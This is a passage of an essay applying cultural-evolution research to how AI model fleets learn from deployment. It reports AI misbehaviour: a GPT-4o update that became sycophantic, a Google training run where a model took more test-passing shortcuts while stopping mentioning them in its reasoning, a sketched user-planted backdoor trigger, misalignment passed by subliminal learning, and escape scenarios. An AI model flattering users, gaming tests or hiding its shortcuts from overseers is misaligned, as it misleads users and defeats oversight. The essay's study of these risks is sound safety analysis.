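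Laboratory experiments avoid the census problem because the researchers decide who can learn from whom. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of different sizes make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. Participants saw how to make a simple tool with a low reward and a complicated one with a high reward. Small groups were much more likely to lose the complicated one for good. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had chains of people learn to edit images and tie difficult knots. According to Whiten and colleagues, chains in which each newcomer could learn from five people did much better than those in which each could learn from only one.

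In a 2010 experiment with paper planes, by contrast, Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen found that planes flew no better when each person could study two or three earlier planes instead of one. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues repeated the experiment with 543 students in chains of eight generations and gave them the same viewing time for each plane.

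| Planes each student could study | Change in flight distance by generation 8 |
|---|---|
| None (one student built all eight planes) | +1.38 m |
| One | +1.21 m |
| Two | +0.22 m |
| Four | −0.23 m |

The changes in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from chance. The larger groups started with more variety and a better best plane, as the theory requires, but failed to make use of these advantages. Students still tended to copy planes that had flown far, but the more planes they saw, the less accurately they copied any of them. Fay and colleagues suggest that four planes were too much to remember.

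In the experiments where larger groups did better, people could look at the scores, study the top performer and ignore everyone else, whereas the paper-plane students had to look at everything. So a larger population seems to help when learners can easily find the best work in it. A developer has an advantage because a computer can store and compare a million scored sessions. But the comparison will find the best sessions only if the scores are accurate.

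### Why complete sharing can backfire

Inventions have to meet before people can combine them. *Greater than the sum of its parts*, a modelling paper, works out what this means for population size. In its model, the number of tools a population ends up with grows with the square of its size, or with the fourth power if the tools come from combining others. Two separate groups of 1,000 people would together have half as many tools of the ordinary kind as one group of 2,000, and an eighth as many combined tools. (Some of the two groups' tools might also be the same.)

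Too much contact can have the opposite effect. In 2016 Derex and Boyd compared equal-sized groups working on a computer-based problem with many possible routes to a solution. In some groups everyone could see everyone else's work, while others were split into partly connected subgroups. Members of the fully connected groups quickly copied whoever was ahead, so they all ended up on the same route. The partly connected groups kept several routes going and reached complex solutions that the fully connected groups never found. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* reports a similar trade-off in a computer model, where better-connected groups become more skilled at fewer things.

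An AI fleet that retrains into a single new version is about as connected as a population can be. Every copy gets the same update, so none keeps working on an older approach. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* finds that transmission from one individual to many can make a large population evolve as if it were much smaller. To avoid this, a developer could train several lines of a model on different parts of the fleet's experience and let them exchange their best results only occasionally. That would cost more than training one line, and customers might wonder why the product behaves differently from day to day.

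### A million days of learning

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt estimated how fast a fleet might learn by 2030. He used two methods to estimate the fleet's size, and both gave roughly a million copies. First, an organisation that can train a 2030 model should have enough computers to run about 1.5 million copies at the speed of human thought. Second, if 250 million people a day each asked the model for a few minutes' worth of text, it would do about a million person-days of work. If the copies pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes, the fleet gains a million days of experience every day, or about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounded down to 2,500.

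His figure measures the amount of experience, but it is a weaker measure of how much anyone can learn from it. Suppose a million doctors each follow one patient for the first day of an illness. Together they will learn an enormous amount about that day, including complications so rare that no single doctor would see them in a career. But they will learn nothing about recovery in the third week, which one doctor could observe by following patients for a month.

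Research often works this way too, because the result of one experiment determines which experiment to run next. Imagine a discovery that takes 100 steps, where nobody can start a step before the previous one is finished. Every copy works on the current step, and each has some chance of completing it in a day. If any copy succeeds, the whole fleet starts on the next step in the morning. The expected time for all 100 steps is as follows, assuming that the copies' attempts are independent:

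| Chance that one copy completes a step in a day | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 158 days | 100 days |
| 1 in a million | About 100,000 days | 158 days |

On the easier problem, a single copy would need about 100,000 days. A thousand copies would work more than 600 times faster, but expanding the fleet to a million would save less than two more months, because no number of copies can finish in under 100 days. On the harder problem, a fleet of a million would finish in five months, while a fleet of a thousand would need more than 270 years.

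A developer can run fewer copies faster. Steinhardt calculated that the hardware for 125 copies could in principle run one copy 25 times as fast, so the hardware for a million copies could instead run 8,000 at that speed. This would shorten the time spent thinking, but not the time spent waiting for cells to grow or for a customer to reply. The Fermat project could use many agents at once partly because its plan was largely known in advance.

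### How quickly the returns diminish

Estimates of how much extra copies help differ widely. Steinhardt expected little loss from running a million copies in parallel, because developers already train on batches of millions of examples at a time. A larger batch gives a more accurate average of how the weights should change, but beyond a limit called the critical batch size, the average is already accurate and more examples add little. Below that limit, doubling the number of sessions can nearly double the benefit.

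Henrich's formula gives much smaller returns, since the gain grows only with the logarithm of the population. Henrich and colleagues cite studies of cities that are consistent with this, in which the logarithm of a city's population strongly predicts how innovative it is, measured by things like new patents. In the model of combined tools, by contrast, doubling the population produces 16 times as many tools.

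These results measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Steinhardt's argument concerns how efficiently a network learns from the data it has. Henrich's formula describes how much the best attempt improves, and the tool model counts how many different inventions a population can hold. A fleet learning the quirks of thousands of software packages may get nearly proportional returns, because each new customer brings packages that the others don't use. A fleet working on one hard problem is closer to Henrich's case. The tool model would apply only if the copies kept producing things different enough to be worth combining.

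### How different the copies are

All these calculations treat each copy as a separate source of ideas, which is doubtful when the copies have identical weights. Suppose a million engineers each propose a battery design, and the quality of the designs follows a normal distribution. If the proposals are independent, the best will be about 4.86 standard deviations above the average.

Now suppose a million copies of one model do the same, and the quality of their designs has a correlation of 0.9. Then 90% of the variance in quality comes from what all the copies share, such as a common misunderstanding of the chemistry. The part that differs from copy to copy has a standard deviation of √0.1 ≈ 0.316, so the best design is only 0.316 × 4.86 = 1.54 standard deviations above the level that the copies share, which is about how far the best of ten independent engineers' designs would be above their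 own average.

| Number of designs | Gain of the best, if independent | Gain of the best, at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.54 |

The shared part is as likely to be bad as good, and running more copies doesn't improve it. Inaccurate grading reduces the gain further. If the errors in the scores vary as much as the designs, the top-scoring design out of a million independent ones is on average 3.44 standard deviations above the mean. With accurate scores, about 2,000 designs would be enough to find one that good.

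The correlation of 0.9 is made up for the example, but there is evidence that language models repeat themselves a great deal. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. The answers mostly compared time to a river or a weaver. The models came from several developers, so mixing models may add less variety than one would hope. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, helps only partly. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models' output was still more clustered than human writing, even with settings that allowed more diverse answers.

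Asking for metaphors is a harsh test, because every model got the same short request and there was nothing to find out. Deployed copies work for different people, on different files, and get different results back. Two copies with the same weights can learn different things if one works on a hospital's scheduling system and the other on a video game. Their similarity matters most when they all need an idea for the same problem. I therefore expect a larger fleet to be much better at gathering facts from many places, but only somewhat better at solving a problem that a thousand copies have already failed to solve.

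### Henrich's formula applied to copies

Henrich's model can show how sameness among copies offsets the benefit of accurate copying. In the bow example, α was 7 and β was 1. Suppose a fleet passes on skills much more accurately, so α falls to 1, but its copies are also much more alike, so β falls to 0.1. The ratio of α to β then rises from 7 to 10, which raises the break-even population from 616 to about 12,400. With a million copies, average skill improves by −1 + 0.1 × (0.577 + 13.8) = 0.44 points per generation, slightly less than it did with a thousand human bowmakers.

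These numbers are also invented. A fleet could do better by reducing α further. If copying is perfect, α is zero and there is no break-even population, because even a small fleet never gets worse. Variety then determines how fast the fleet improves.

Zhong and colleagues used a version of this model to simulate people who use AI in creative work. They assumed that relying on AI to produce most of the work halves both the loss in copying and the spread of results, while using it only for advice cuts the loss by 20% and the spread by 5%. The heavy users were ahead at first, but the light users overtook them after 18 generations. Although the simulation is about people, a fleet could also gain early and fall behind later if its developer judges each training method only by the next version.

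A fleet can avoid a Tasmanian kind of loss because a developer can save the old weights in a file, while a human population has to keep a skill alive by remembering and practicing it. Human societies can occasionally try to reconstruct a lost skill from an artifact. Women in Tonga lost a fine weaving technique after European contact, and weavers later began to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum. A developer with the old weights could recover a lost skill without having to work out how it was done. So a fleet needs many copies mainly to discover new things, and much less to keep old skills.

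### Mistakes, chance meetings and shocks

When Patel asked Henrich in 2025 whether AIs would have a superhuman collective brain, Henrich worried mostly about losing variety. He said a huge number of innovations began when somebody copied something incorrectly and got a better result. He also said chance meetings matter, and mentioned a study of Silicon Valley that tracked people's phones and found that companies were more likely to cite each other's patents if their employees went to the same coffee shops. Human societies also face repeated wars, pandemics and bad weather, which force them to try something new. Henrich worried about a system that was too uniform and had too few such shocks, though he said he had no strong opinions.

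Mistakes are the easiest of these to supply, because language models make plenty of them. Patel suggested that a hallucination, in which a model states something false, is at some level no different from creativity, and Henrich agreed there might be a way to harness this. But a useful mistake has to be kept until somebody notices that it is useful. Jens Reimer's kayak rudder was a mistake that turned out to work as a keel. A developer who discards every session containing an error would throw away mistakes like this before anyone found a use for them.

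On chance meetings, Patel replied that AIs could in effect meet everyone at once. That removes the need for two engineers to be in the same coffee shop, but their conversation is valuable because they know different things. Two fresh copies of a model have the same information, so communication between them becomes useful only after they have worked on different problems for a while.

The shocks a fleet meets depend on where it works. A fleet with millions of customers will run into new laws, broken software and strange requests whether or not its developer plans for them, but one that practises only on problems its developer wrote will face just the surprises the developer included.

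Patel also argued that AIs could explore more variety than people do. Companies struggle to copy a successful team, or even to keep its culture going after the founders leave. If the team were made up of AIs, its owner could copy it a thousand times and set the copies to work on a thousand hardware problems. The owner could also copy a team that made decisions differently and compare the results.

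Henrich found this interesting as a broad sketch but worried about copying too faithfully, because a team that works brilliantly today might not work in ten years, when everything around it has changed. He suggested having "lots of different variants" of the team. This would meet much of his objection if the variants really differ. A thousand teams with the same weights and different job titles may still all produce the same ideas, such as comparing time to a river.

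People have also tried things that no planner would have thought to test. Henrich's example is his own theory that one branch of Christianity, by changing whom people could marry, broke Europe's large kin networks into small families and helped transform its societies. He doubted that an AI would have thought of that. The church wasn't trying to bring about modern Europe either. The effects took centuries to appear, so a developer comparing a thousand variants over six months would probably have dropped that one early.

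## Identify who decides what is kept

The cassava villagers chose for themselves whom to copy, whereas one company decides what a whole fleet will learn from. The difference is real, although people have never chosen quite as freely as the cassava story suggests.

### How people choose whom to copy

People follow some rules about what to copy. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of favouring information about other people over information about things. People also follow rules about whom to copy and when. They copy those who seem competent or successful, copy what most others do, and copy more when they are unsure or when working something out alone would take a lot of effort.

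Copying successful people brings useless habits along with the useful ones. A boy who copies the best hunter's bow may copy his hat too. Prestige is a shortcut for people who can't yet judge skill. A newcomer can see whom the other villagers listen to long before she can tell who makes the best nets, but this misleads her if they listen to someone because he is rich. Singh and colleagues include both differences in status and people's biases in judging whether a practice works among the things that shape traditions.

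Copying the majority is a conservative rule. Suppose each young person looks at three random adults and does what at least two of them do. If 60% of adults follow a practice, about 65% of the next generation will (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648). If only 5% follow it, the share falls to about 0.7%. The rule protects a good tradition from occasional copying errors, but it eliminates most improvements while they are still rare.

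Groups compete too. A village that manages its water well may grow faster than its neighbours, attract migrants, win a war over land or be copied by other villages. This competition can preserve a practice whose benefit no single household would notice. It may take generations, and it favours anything that helps a group win, including skill at war.

### Examiners and censors

Some people have always had far more say than others in what the next generation learns. For most of the time between 1313 and 1905, Chinese governments examined candidates for office on classic texts as interpreted by one 12th-century philosopher, Zhu Xi, so ambitious boys memorised his commentaries. A school board that picks a textbook makes the same kind of decision on a smaller scale. The Catholic Church kept a list of forbidden books for four centuries, and after Galileo's trial in 1633 it banned the publication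 of anything he wrote. His book on mechanics came out in 1638 anyway, because a printer in Protestant Leiden was willing to publish it.

Recommendation algorithms are a newer kind of selector. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research showing that Twitter's suggestions of whom to follow helped the most popular accounts most. They add that companies often design such algorithms to keep users engaged, because engagement brings in money.

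A developer has the same kind of control over what is kept as a church or an examination board, but more of it. It can replace what every copy has learned in a matter of days, and no copy can secretly keep what was removed. Customers can still switch to another developer, much as Galileo took his work to another city.

### Whose sessions the developer collects

For each model generation, the developer decides whose sessions to collect, which ones to filter out, what to reward, and which version to release or withdraw. Users have the most say over whose sessions are collected. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026). Anthropic asks users whether it may train on theirs, and its *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) explains what happens if they agree.

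| Developer | Can train on | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Conversations on services for individuals, unless the user opts out | Temporary chats, and business customers' data unless they opt in |
| Anthropic | Chats and coding sessions on its consumer plans, if the user allows it | Incognito chats, and raw files from connected services such as Google Drive |

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) explains that the consumer terms do not cover companies, governments and schools that use Claude under commercial contracts. If a consumer allows training, Anthropic keeps new chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. It may use conversations flagged by its safety systems to train models that detect harmful content, even if the consumer has not allowed training.

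Other companies have similar policies. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the chatbots whose makers collect conversations to improve them. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots do this by default.

These terms affect what a fleet can learn. A student's homework question may end up in the training data, while a bank's three-month software migration usually won't, even though it contains far more that is new to the model. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel expects developers to try to get around this limit. They might give discounts to companies that share their sessions, or withhold their best models from those that don't.

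### What the developer rewards and releases

The later decisions are made inside the company, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes them in unusual detail. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt. The company scores each response on things like whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, and someone has to decide how much each score counts. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

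Before a release, OpenAI tests the new version on standard sets of problems and checks its safety. Experienced staff also talk to the model to see whether anything seems wrong, which they call a "vibe check". If all goes well, the company gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people who still have the old one. A village can't try out its next generation on a few people before deciding whether to have it.

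### Selection and imperfect transmission

A population can change because some members have more influence than others, or because learners alter what they learn. In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the two. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, applies it to culture. Dividing through by average influence, it says

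change in average = cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄.

Here z is how much of some trait a member of the older generation has, w is how many learners that member influences, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term measures selection. Its covariance, cov(w, z), is positive if people with more of the trait also have more learners. The second term measures the effect of imperfect transmission. It averages Δz, the difference between how much of the trait a learner ends up with and how much the person they learned from had, giving more weight to people with more learners.

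As an example, Nettle simulated how the complexity of songs changed among 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five older ones. In one simulation, learners preferred singers with simple songs, and the songs became simpler. In another, learners chose singers at random but forgot some of the surprising notes and filled the gaps with obvious ones. The songs became simpler at almost the same rate, even without selection. In a third, singers with complicated songs had the most prestige and attracted the most learners. The songs still became simpler, because forgetting removed more complexity than selection added.

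Language models, too, change what they learn. Guo and colleagues trained models on their own unfiltered text, and "wrung" turned into "wringed" even though nobody had selected for regular verbs. A developer who sees a fleet become blander over several generations therefore can't conclude that its graders prefer bland answers, because the training itself may be making unusual answers less common.

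Nettle doubts that culture fits the equation well. Two colleagues who keep revising a theory together influence each other, so neither is simply the other's ancestor, and nobody can count the people each has influenced. A fleet fits better. Sessions with an old version can influence the new version, but the new version can't influence sessions that are already over, and the developer has a list of the sessions it used. Nettle also worries that ancestry means little if there are too many parents, and this applies fully to fleets. A new version has millions of sessions as parents, and it is usually hard to tell which of them gave it a particular habit.

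### How good a filter has to be

Suppose 10% of a fleet's sessions end in a correct answer, and a grader keeps 95% of the correct sessions and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 sessions, it keeps 95 of the 100 correct ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 68% of the sessions it keeps (95 of 140) are correct.

To put this into the Price equation, let z be 1 for a correct session and 0 for a wrong one, and let w be the chance that the grader keeps it. The average of w is 0.14. The covariance of w and z is 0.095 − 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.081, and 0.081 / 0.14 = 0.58. Selection therefore raises the share of correct sessions by 58 percentage points, from 10% to 68%. If the next version is correct only 40% of the time on similar problems, imperfect transmission accounts for the 28-point drop from 68%.

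The same grader does much worse on harder problems. If only 1% of sessions are correct, it keeps 9.5 correct sessions for every 49.5 wrong ones, so only 16% of the training data is correct. A grader that works well on routine tasks can therefore pass on mostly errors from the problems where a discovery would be most valuable. For 90% of the kept sessions to be correct, the grader could let through only about one in 940 wrong sessions.

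A mixture that is 16% correct is still better than one that is 1% correct, so a developer might hope to improve it further by repeating the process. Whether this works depends on the kind of mistakes the grader makes. The next table assumes that each new version exactly reproduces the mixture it was trained on.

| Correct at the start | Kept after one round | Kept after two rounds, if the grader errs at random | Kept after two rounds, if the same wrong answers always fool it |
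|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 98% | 67% |
| 1% | 16% | 78% | 15% |

In the last column, 5% of the wrong answers are convincing enough to pass every time, and the rest never pass. After one round, the only wrong answers left are the convincing ones, which the grader can't remove. On the harder problem, the grader now accepts 99% of the new version's sessions, although 84% of them are wrong. A developer who relied on the grader's scores would think the problem was solved.

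Adding another grader helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. This is one reason to have several different models check each solution, as POLIS did, and to prefer running a program over asking a model whether the program looks right.

### Keeping what nobody understands

The Hadza bowmakers and the cassava villages kept useful practices that nobody could explain. A central grader can also keep such practices if it scores outcomes. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from which moves led to wins in games against itself. This training needed no theory of why a move was good. In its second game against Lee, AlphaGo made a move that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 times. Brinkmann and colleagues describe the move as a break with centuries of tradition. A teacher who marked moves by how sensible they looked would probably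 have trained AlphaGo not to play it.

Grading each step is riskier. If a copy working on cassava soaked the root for an extra day and could give no reason, a grader that rewards well-justified steps would mark that session down, and the next version would skip the extra day. Developers still have good reasons to grade steps, since this can catch a copy that reached the right answer by cheating, but they will sometimes throw away a useful step along with the suspicious ones.

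Even an outcome score would fail with cassava if the developer recorded the outcome too soon. Rinsing the root takes little work and makes it taste fine, so a score based on taste and preparation time would favour this dangerous recipe in every model generation until somebody connected it to the slow poisoning. Households in South America faced the same delay, but they used different recipes, so careful households remained for comparison when others fell ill. If the developer replaces every copy in a fleet with a version trained on the best-scoring recipe, no copy is left using the safe one.

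### When the selector gets it wrong

In April 2025 OpenAI made a mistake of this sort with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. The new version encouraged users' doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks that this reward and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. A small increase in the weight given to clicks can be enough to make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. Suppose the main reward gives the frank answer 8 points and the flattering one 5, while users' clicks give the frank answer 4 points and the flattering one 9. If clicks count for 30% of the total, the frank answer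 scores higher, by 6.8 to 6.2. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.6 to 6.4, and training will push the model towards flattery.

OpenAI had a chance to catch this. Some of the staff who talked to the new version before release thought it felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, the results on the standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI released it based on those results, and later called this the wrong decision.

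OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said that it will treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to stop a release, even if test results look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concedes that one default personality cannot suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

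Google described a different mistake in October 2026. It had meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem, but it accidentally applied the penalty to the reasoning the model wrote before answering as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

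To measure the effect, Google studied a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the written reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

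The problem in Google's training run is a more worrying kind than OpenAI's mistake, even though it did not reach the public. Users noticed the flattery from OpenAI's model within days. When a model has learned to leave things out of its reasoning, its developer has a harder time noticing the problem. If that reasoning helps decide which sessions to keep, the next generation will learn from shortcuts that look like honest work.

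### Undoing mistakes

OpenAI's four-day recovery shows the main advantage of a single selector. A developer can remove a harmful habit from every copy it runs by loading the old weights, while a society has to persuade people to drop the habit one by one. But restoring the old weights doesn't help a user who has already quit a job on the model's advice.

Removing one lesson while keeping the rest is harder. A developer can delete a session from its records, but the weights don't contain it as a separate item. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states that if a user withdraws permission, Anthropic stops using that user's stored chats in future training, but the chats remain part of models it has already trained. To be sure of removing what the model learned from a session, the developer would have to go back to a version from before that session and train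 again without it.

Central control also lets testers examine one file of weights and learn something about a million copies. This advantage shrinks as updates become more frequent. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk first given in 2025, points out that many methods for testing and aligning models assume a single model that stays the same. Patel makes a similar point about regulation. If a developer updates its model every day, a thorough check before release covers a version people may never use, so he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections.

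A developer can get some of this back by updating less often, but it would then learn more slowly from its users, and competitors might keep updating more often.

### Whose purposes the selection serves

A household that chose a bad cassava recipe suffered for it, so it had a strong reason to choose well. A developer suffers only if its customers notice and leave, or if a court or regulator steps in. Customers will quickly notice if a programming tool produces broken code. But they may like a chatbot that flatters them, as the first users did in the sycophancy case.

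A developer may also deliberately select for behaviour that its users would not choose. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that the market may favour appealing AI products whether or not they are good for people. A company that earns more when conversations last longer has a reason to reward answers that invite another question. The training data would then contain many real, well-documented successes at keeping people talking. The Price equation does not distinguish this from progress, because it applies to whatever trait the developer selects for.

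The older human selectors also had their own aims. Chinese emperors wanted loyal officials, and the Church wanted orthodox readers. The Chinese examinations still produced some able administrators, so a selector's private aims don't necessarily ruin what it selects. But because selectors have such aims, we can't safely assume that a practice survives in a fleet because it is useful to the people the fleet works for.

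### Users who want to teach the wrong thing

Because a fleet learns from its users, some of them can try to teach it something harmful. Patel asks how developers would stop users from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as an odd phrase.

Suppose a saboteur opens a few hundred accounts and holds ordinary conversations about software. Whenever a conversation contains a certain meaningless phrase, the saboteur gives a thumbs-up to code with a subtle security hole. Honest users' sessions normally correct a bad habit because they greatly outnumber the saboteur's and reward the opposite behavior. They can't correct this one because honest users never type the phrase, so all the fleet's evidence about how to respond to it comes from the saboteur. The developer's tests won't find the habit either unless they happen to include the phrase.

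Human cultures face propaganda and fraud, but a lie told in one village spreads to others only if people there repeat it. In a fleet, a lesson that gets past the filter in one region reaches every copy with the next release. The developer can defend against this by limiting how much any group of accounts contributes, checking code with tools that don't depend on users' opinions, and keeping the old weights. Each defense requires someone to suspect a problem or to have prepared for one.

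### Where one developer's control ends

OpenAI's decision to withdraw its flattering update had no effect on models from Google, Anthropic or other developers. Each developer decides what to keep, and customers can move between them. This is the closest thing AI has to competition between groups. A practice that one company discards can survive at another if it is useful, or if it is harmful but makes money.

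A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the power to withdraw it. Anyone who has downloaded the file can keep using it and train it on whatever they like, as Cursor did with Moonshot's models. The developer may release a corrected version, but it can't make people switch.

Notes and skill files are also hard to withdraw. Suppose a copy adds a wrong fix for a software failure to a shared library. If the developer restores last month's weights, the restored copies will read the same library and make the same mistake. If the library is public, models from other companies may read it too. To undo the error, somebody has to find the note and every later note based on it.

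### Traits that pass through harmless data

A filter can fail even when the developer has read every line and found nothing wrong. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved a certain animal, such as an owl, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the responses that consisted entirely of properly formatted numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, without telling it anything about animals, and it came to favour the same animal, an effect they called subliminal learning. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that misalignment, a tendency to pursue harmful aims, can pass in the same way from the model that generates the data to the model trained on it.

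A toy network with two weights, a and b, shows how this is possible. Suppose the numbers it writes depend on a + b, while its preference for owls depends on b alone. Raising b by 1 strengthens the teacher's preference for owls and also raises its numbers by 1. A student that starts from the original weights then trains to match those numbers. Both weights affect the numbers equally, so training raises each by 0.5. The student thus gains half of the teacher's added preference for owls from data that contain only numbers. Real networks are far more complicated, but researchers suspect that a similar entanglement is responsible.

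The weights that produce numbers in a different network may have nothing to do with owls. This fits the evidence. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that subliminal learning does not appear when teacher and student come from different original models, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) finds it much weaker between models than within one. Fleets are especially exposed because a developer that repeatedly updates the same model is training it on the output of a closely related model, which is when hidden traits pass most easily. A human pupil's brain differs from the teacher's, so a list of numbers probably carries little risk of passing on hidden traits.

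Subliminal learning may be too fragile to matter much in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on training only a small set of extra weights added to the main network. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on context. In one test, they trained the model Qwen on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The share of Qwen's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the same standing instructions as in training, but only to 12.9% without them.

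This is reassuring about a company like Cursor, which adjusts all of its model's weights, but less so about other developers. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using a training service whose methods OpenAI does not disclose. Nief and colleagues worry that someone could deliberately use the effect to hide signals in training data.

A developer may be able to find such a trait by looking at the weights instead of the data. Egan and colleagues take several different datasets from one teacher, train a student on each and compare how the weights change. The student learns different things about the tasks from each dataset, but the hidden trait pushes the weights in the same direction every time. Unlike earlier defences, this one does not require the developer to know which trait to look for. In tests on animal preferences, the researchers recovered the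 hidden trait and suppressed it with almost no effect on the model's other work.

A fleet would supply many different datasets from one teacher. But a useful habit that the copies show in all their work, such as checking a file before deleting it, might also push the weights in a constant direction. Someone at the company would still have to find out what each direction does and decide whether to keep it.

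## Work out what this implies about the speed and danger of AI

How much time a developer has to track down a hidden habit depends on how fast its models improve, and on how much harm they could do in the meantime. One reassuring argument starts from the fact that deployed copies lack continual learning:

1. An AI could overpower people only by coping with situations that nobody had trained it for.
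2. To cope with them, it would have to learn lastingly on the job, keeping what it found out and building on it.
3. Current models can't do this.
4. Current models therefore can't overpower people, and later ones won't be able to until somebody solves continual learning.

The claim about current models is well supported if it refers to single copies. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a test, based on a complicated board game, that suggests AI still struggles to learn from experience.

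That may change. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two experimental designs from researchers at Google. Titans has a memory network that changes its own weights when it processes surprising text. In its successor, Hope, some parts of the network change quickly to pick up new material, and others change slowly to retain it. An ordinary model that learned two rare languages one after the other forgot the first once it started on the second, but a version with three of Hope's memory levels kept nearly all of the first. These models were small, but the reassurance would end as soon as a developer got something similar to work in a large one.

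The commenter who debated Byrnes in 2026 imagined a million copies of a future Claude helping to train their successor. This commenter rejects the second step and thinks progress from one generation to the next is enough.

The commenter is right that a population can progress even if each member eventually loses everything it has learned, as human populations do even though people die. But members have to remember things for long enough to discover something worth passing on. If Jens Reimer had woken up each morning with no memory of the day before, he might have gone on trailing lines behind his kayak and never tried the wooden plate. An AI copy can often remember enough to make a discovery within one long session, or over several with the help of notes, so the second step of the argument requires more than a fleet needs.

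Byrnes doubts that language models will ever match people at creating new knowledge, but he expects somebody to invent a different kind of AI that learns more like a brain. He thinks it could go from obscurity to far beyond human ability within two years. In early 2026, when an interviewer pressed him for a probability of doom, he said 90%, with caveats.

### Dangers that need only a better next generation

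*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that retraining a model every month on successful coding sessions might produce very powerful coding agents, but would not be continual learning. Such an agent could still do a lot of damage. Most software flaws resemble earlier ones, so a model trained on thousands of security sessions can find new examples without learning anything lasting on the job.

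| Danger | Is a better next generation enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into ordinary software | Yes | The same kinds of flaw recur |
| Manipulating many users | Yes | What works on one person often works on others |
| Speeding up AI research | Partly | Much of the work is routine, but new ideas may take months of trial and error |
| Escaping human control and staying free | Probably not | People would keep changing their defences |
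| Running a hostile organisation for years | Probably not | Much of the relevant knowledge would be local and new |

An escaped copy would also lose access to the developer's retraining, so no better generation would follow it unless it could gather the data and computing power to train one itself.

How fast a developer retrains also matters. Suppose defenders change something important every week, and a developer takes two weeks to train and test each version, then uses it for four. The model's newest lessons are two changes out of date on release day and six by the time the next version replaces it. At Cursor's pace of one round every five hours, this lag would almost disappear. But live training helps mainly with situations that many copies meet, so a copy facing a situation no others have met would still have to work it out alone.

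### Whether culture's sudden effect will recur

Some AI safety researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many fields while the methods that kept its behaviour in line stop working. They often cite human history, in which abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Quintin Pope, 2023) argues that humans had this jump for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

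In Pope's account, evolution was extremely wasteful because what animals learned during their lives died with them, and only small genetic changes reached the next generation. Culture ended this waste by letting people pass on some of what they had learned.

Pope estimates the size of the effect by assuming that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation. If only one in 10,000 of these enters the shared culture, that is still about 120,000 updates, compared with a single update to the genes. He concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

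The estimate treats one update in a brain as worth about as much as one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better, but nobody has a good way of comparing them. The result also depends heavily on what fraction of their updates people keep. If they kept one in a million, culture would be 1,200 times faster than evolution, and if they kept about one in a billion, it would be no faster.

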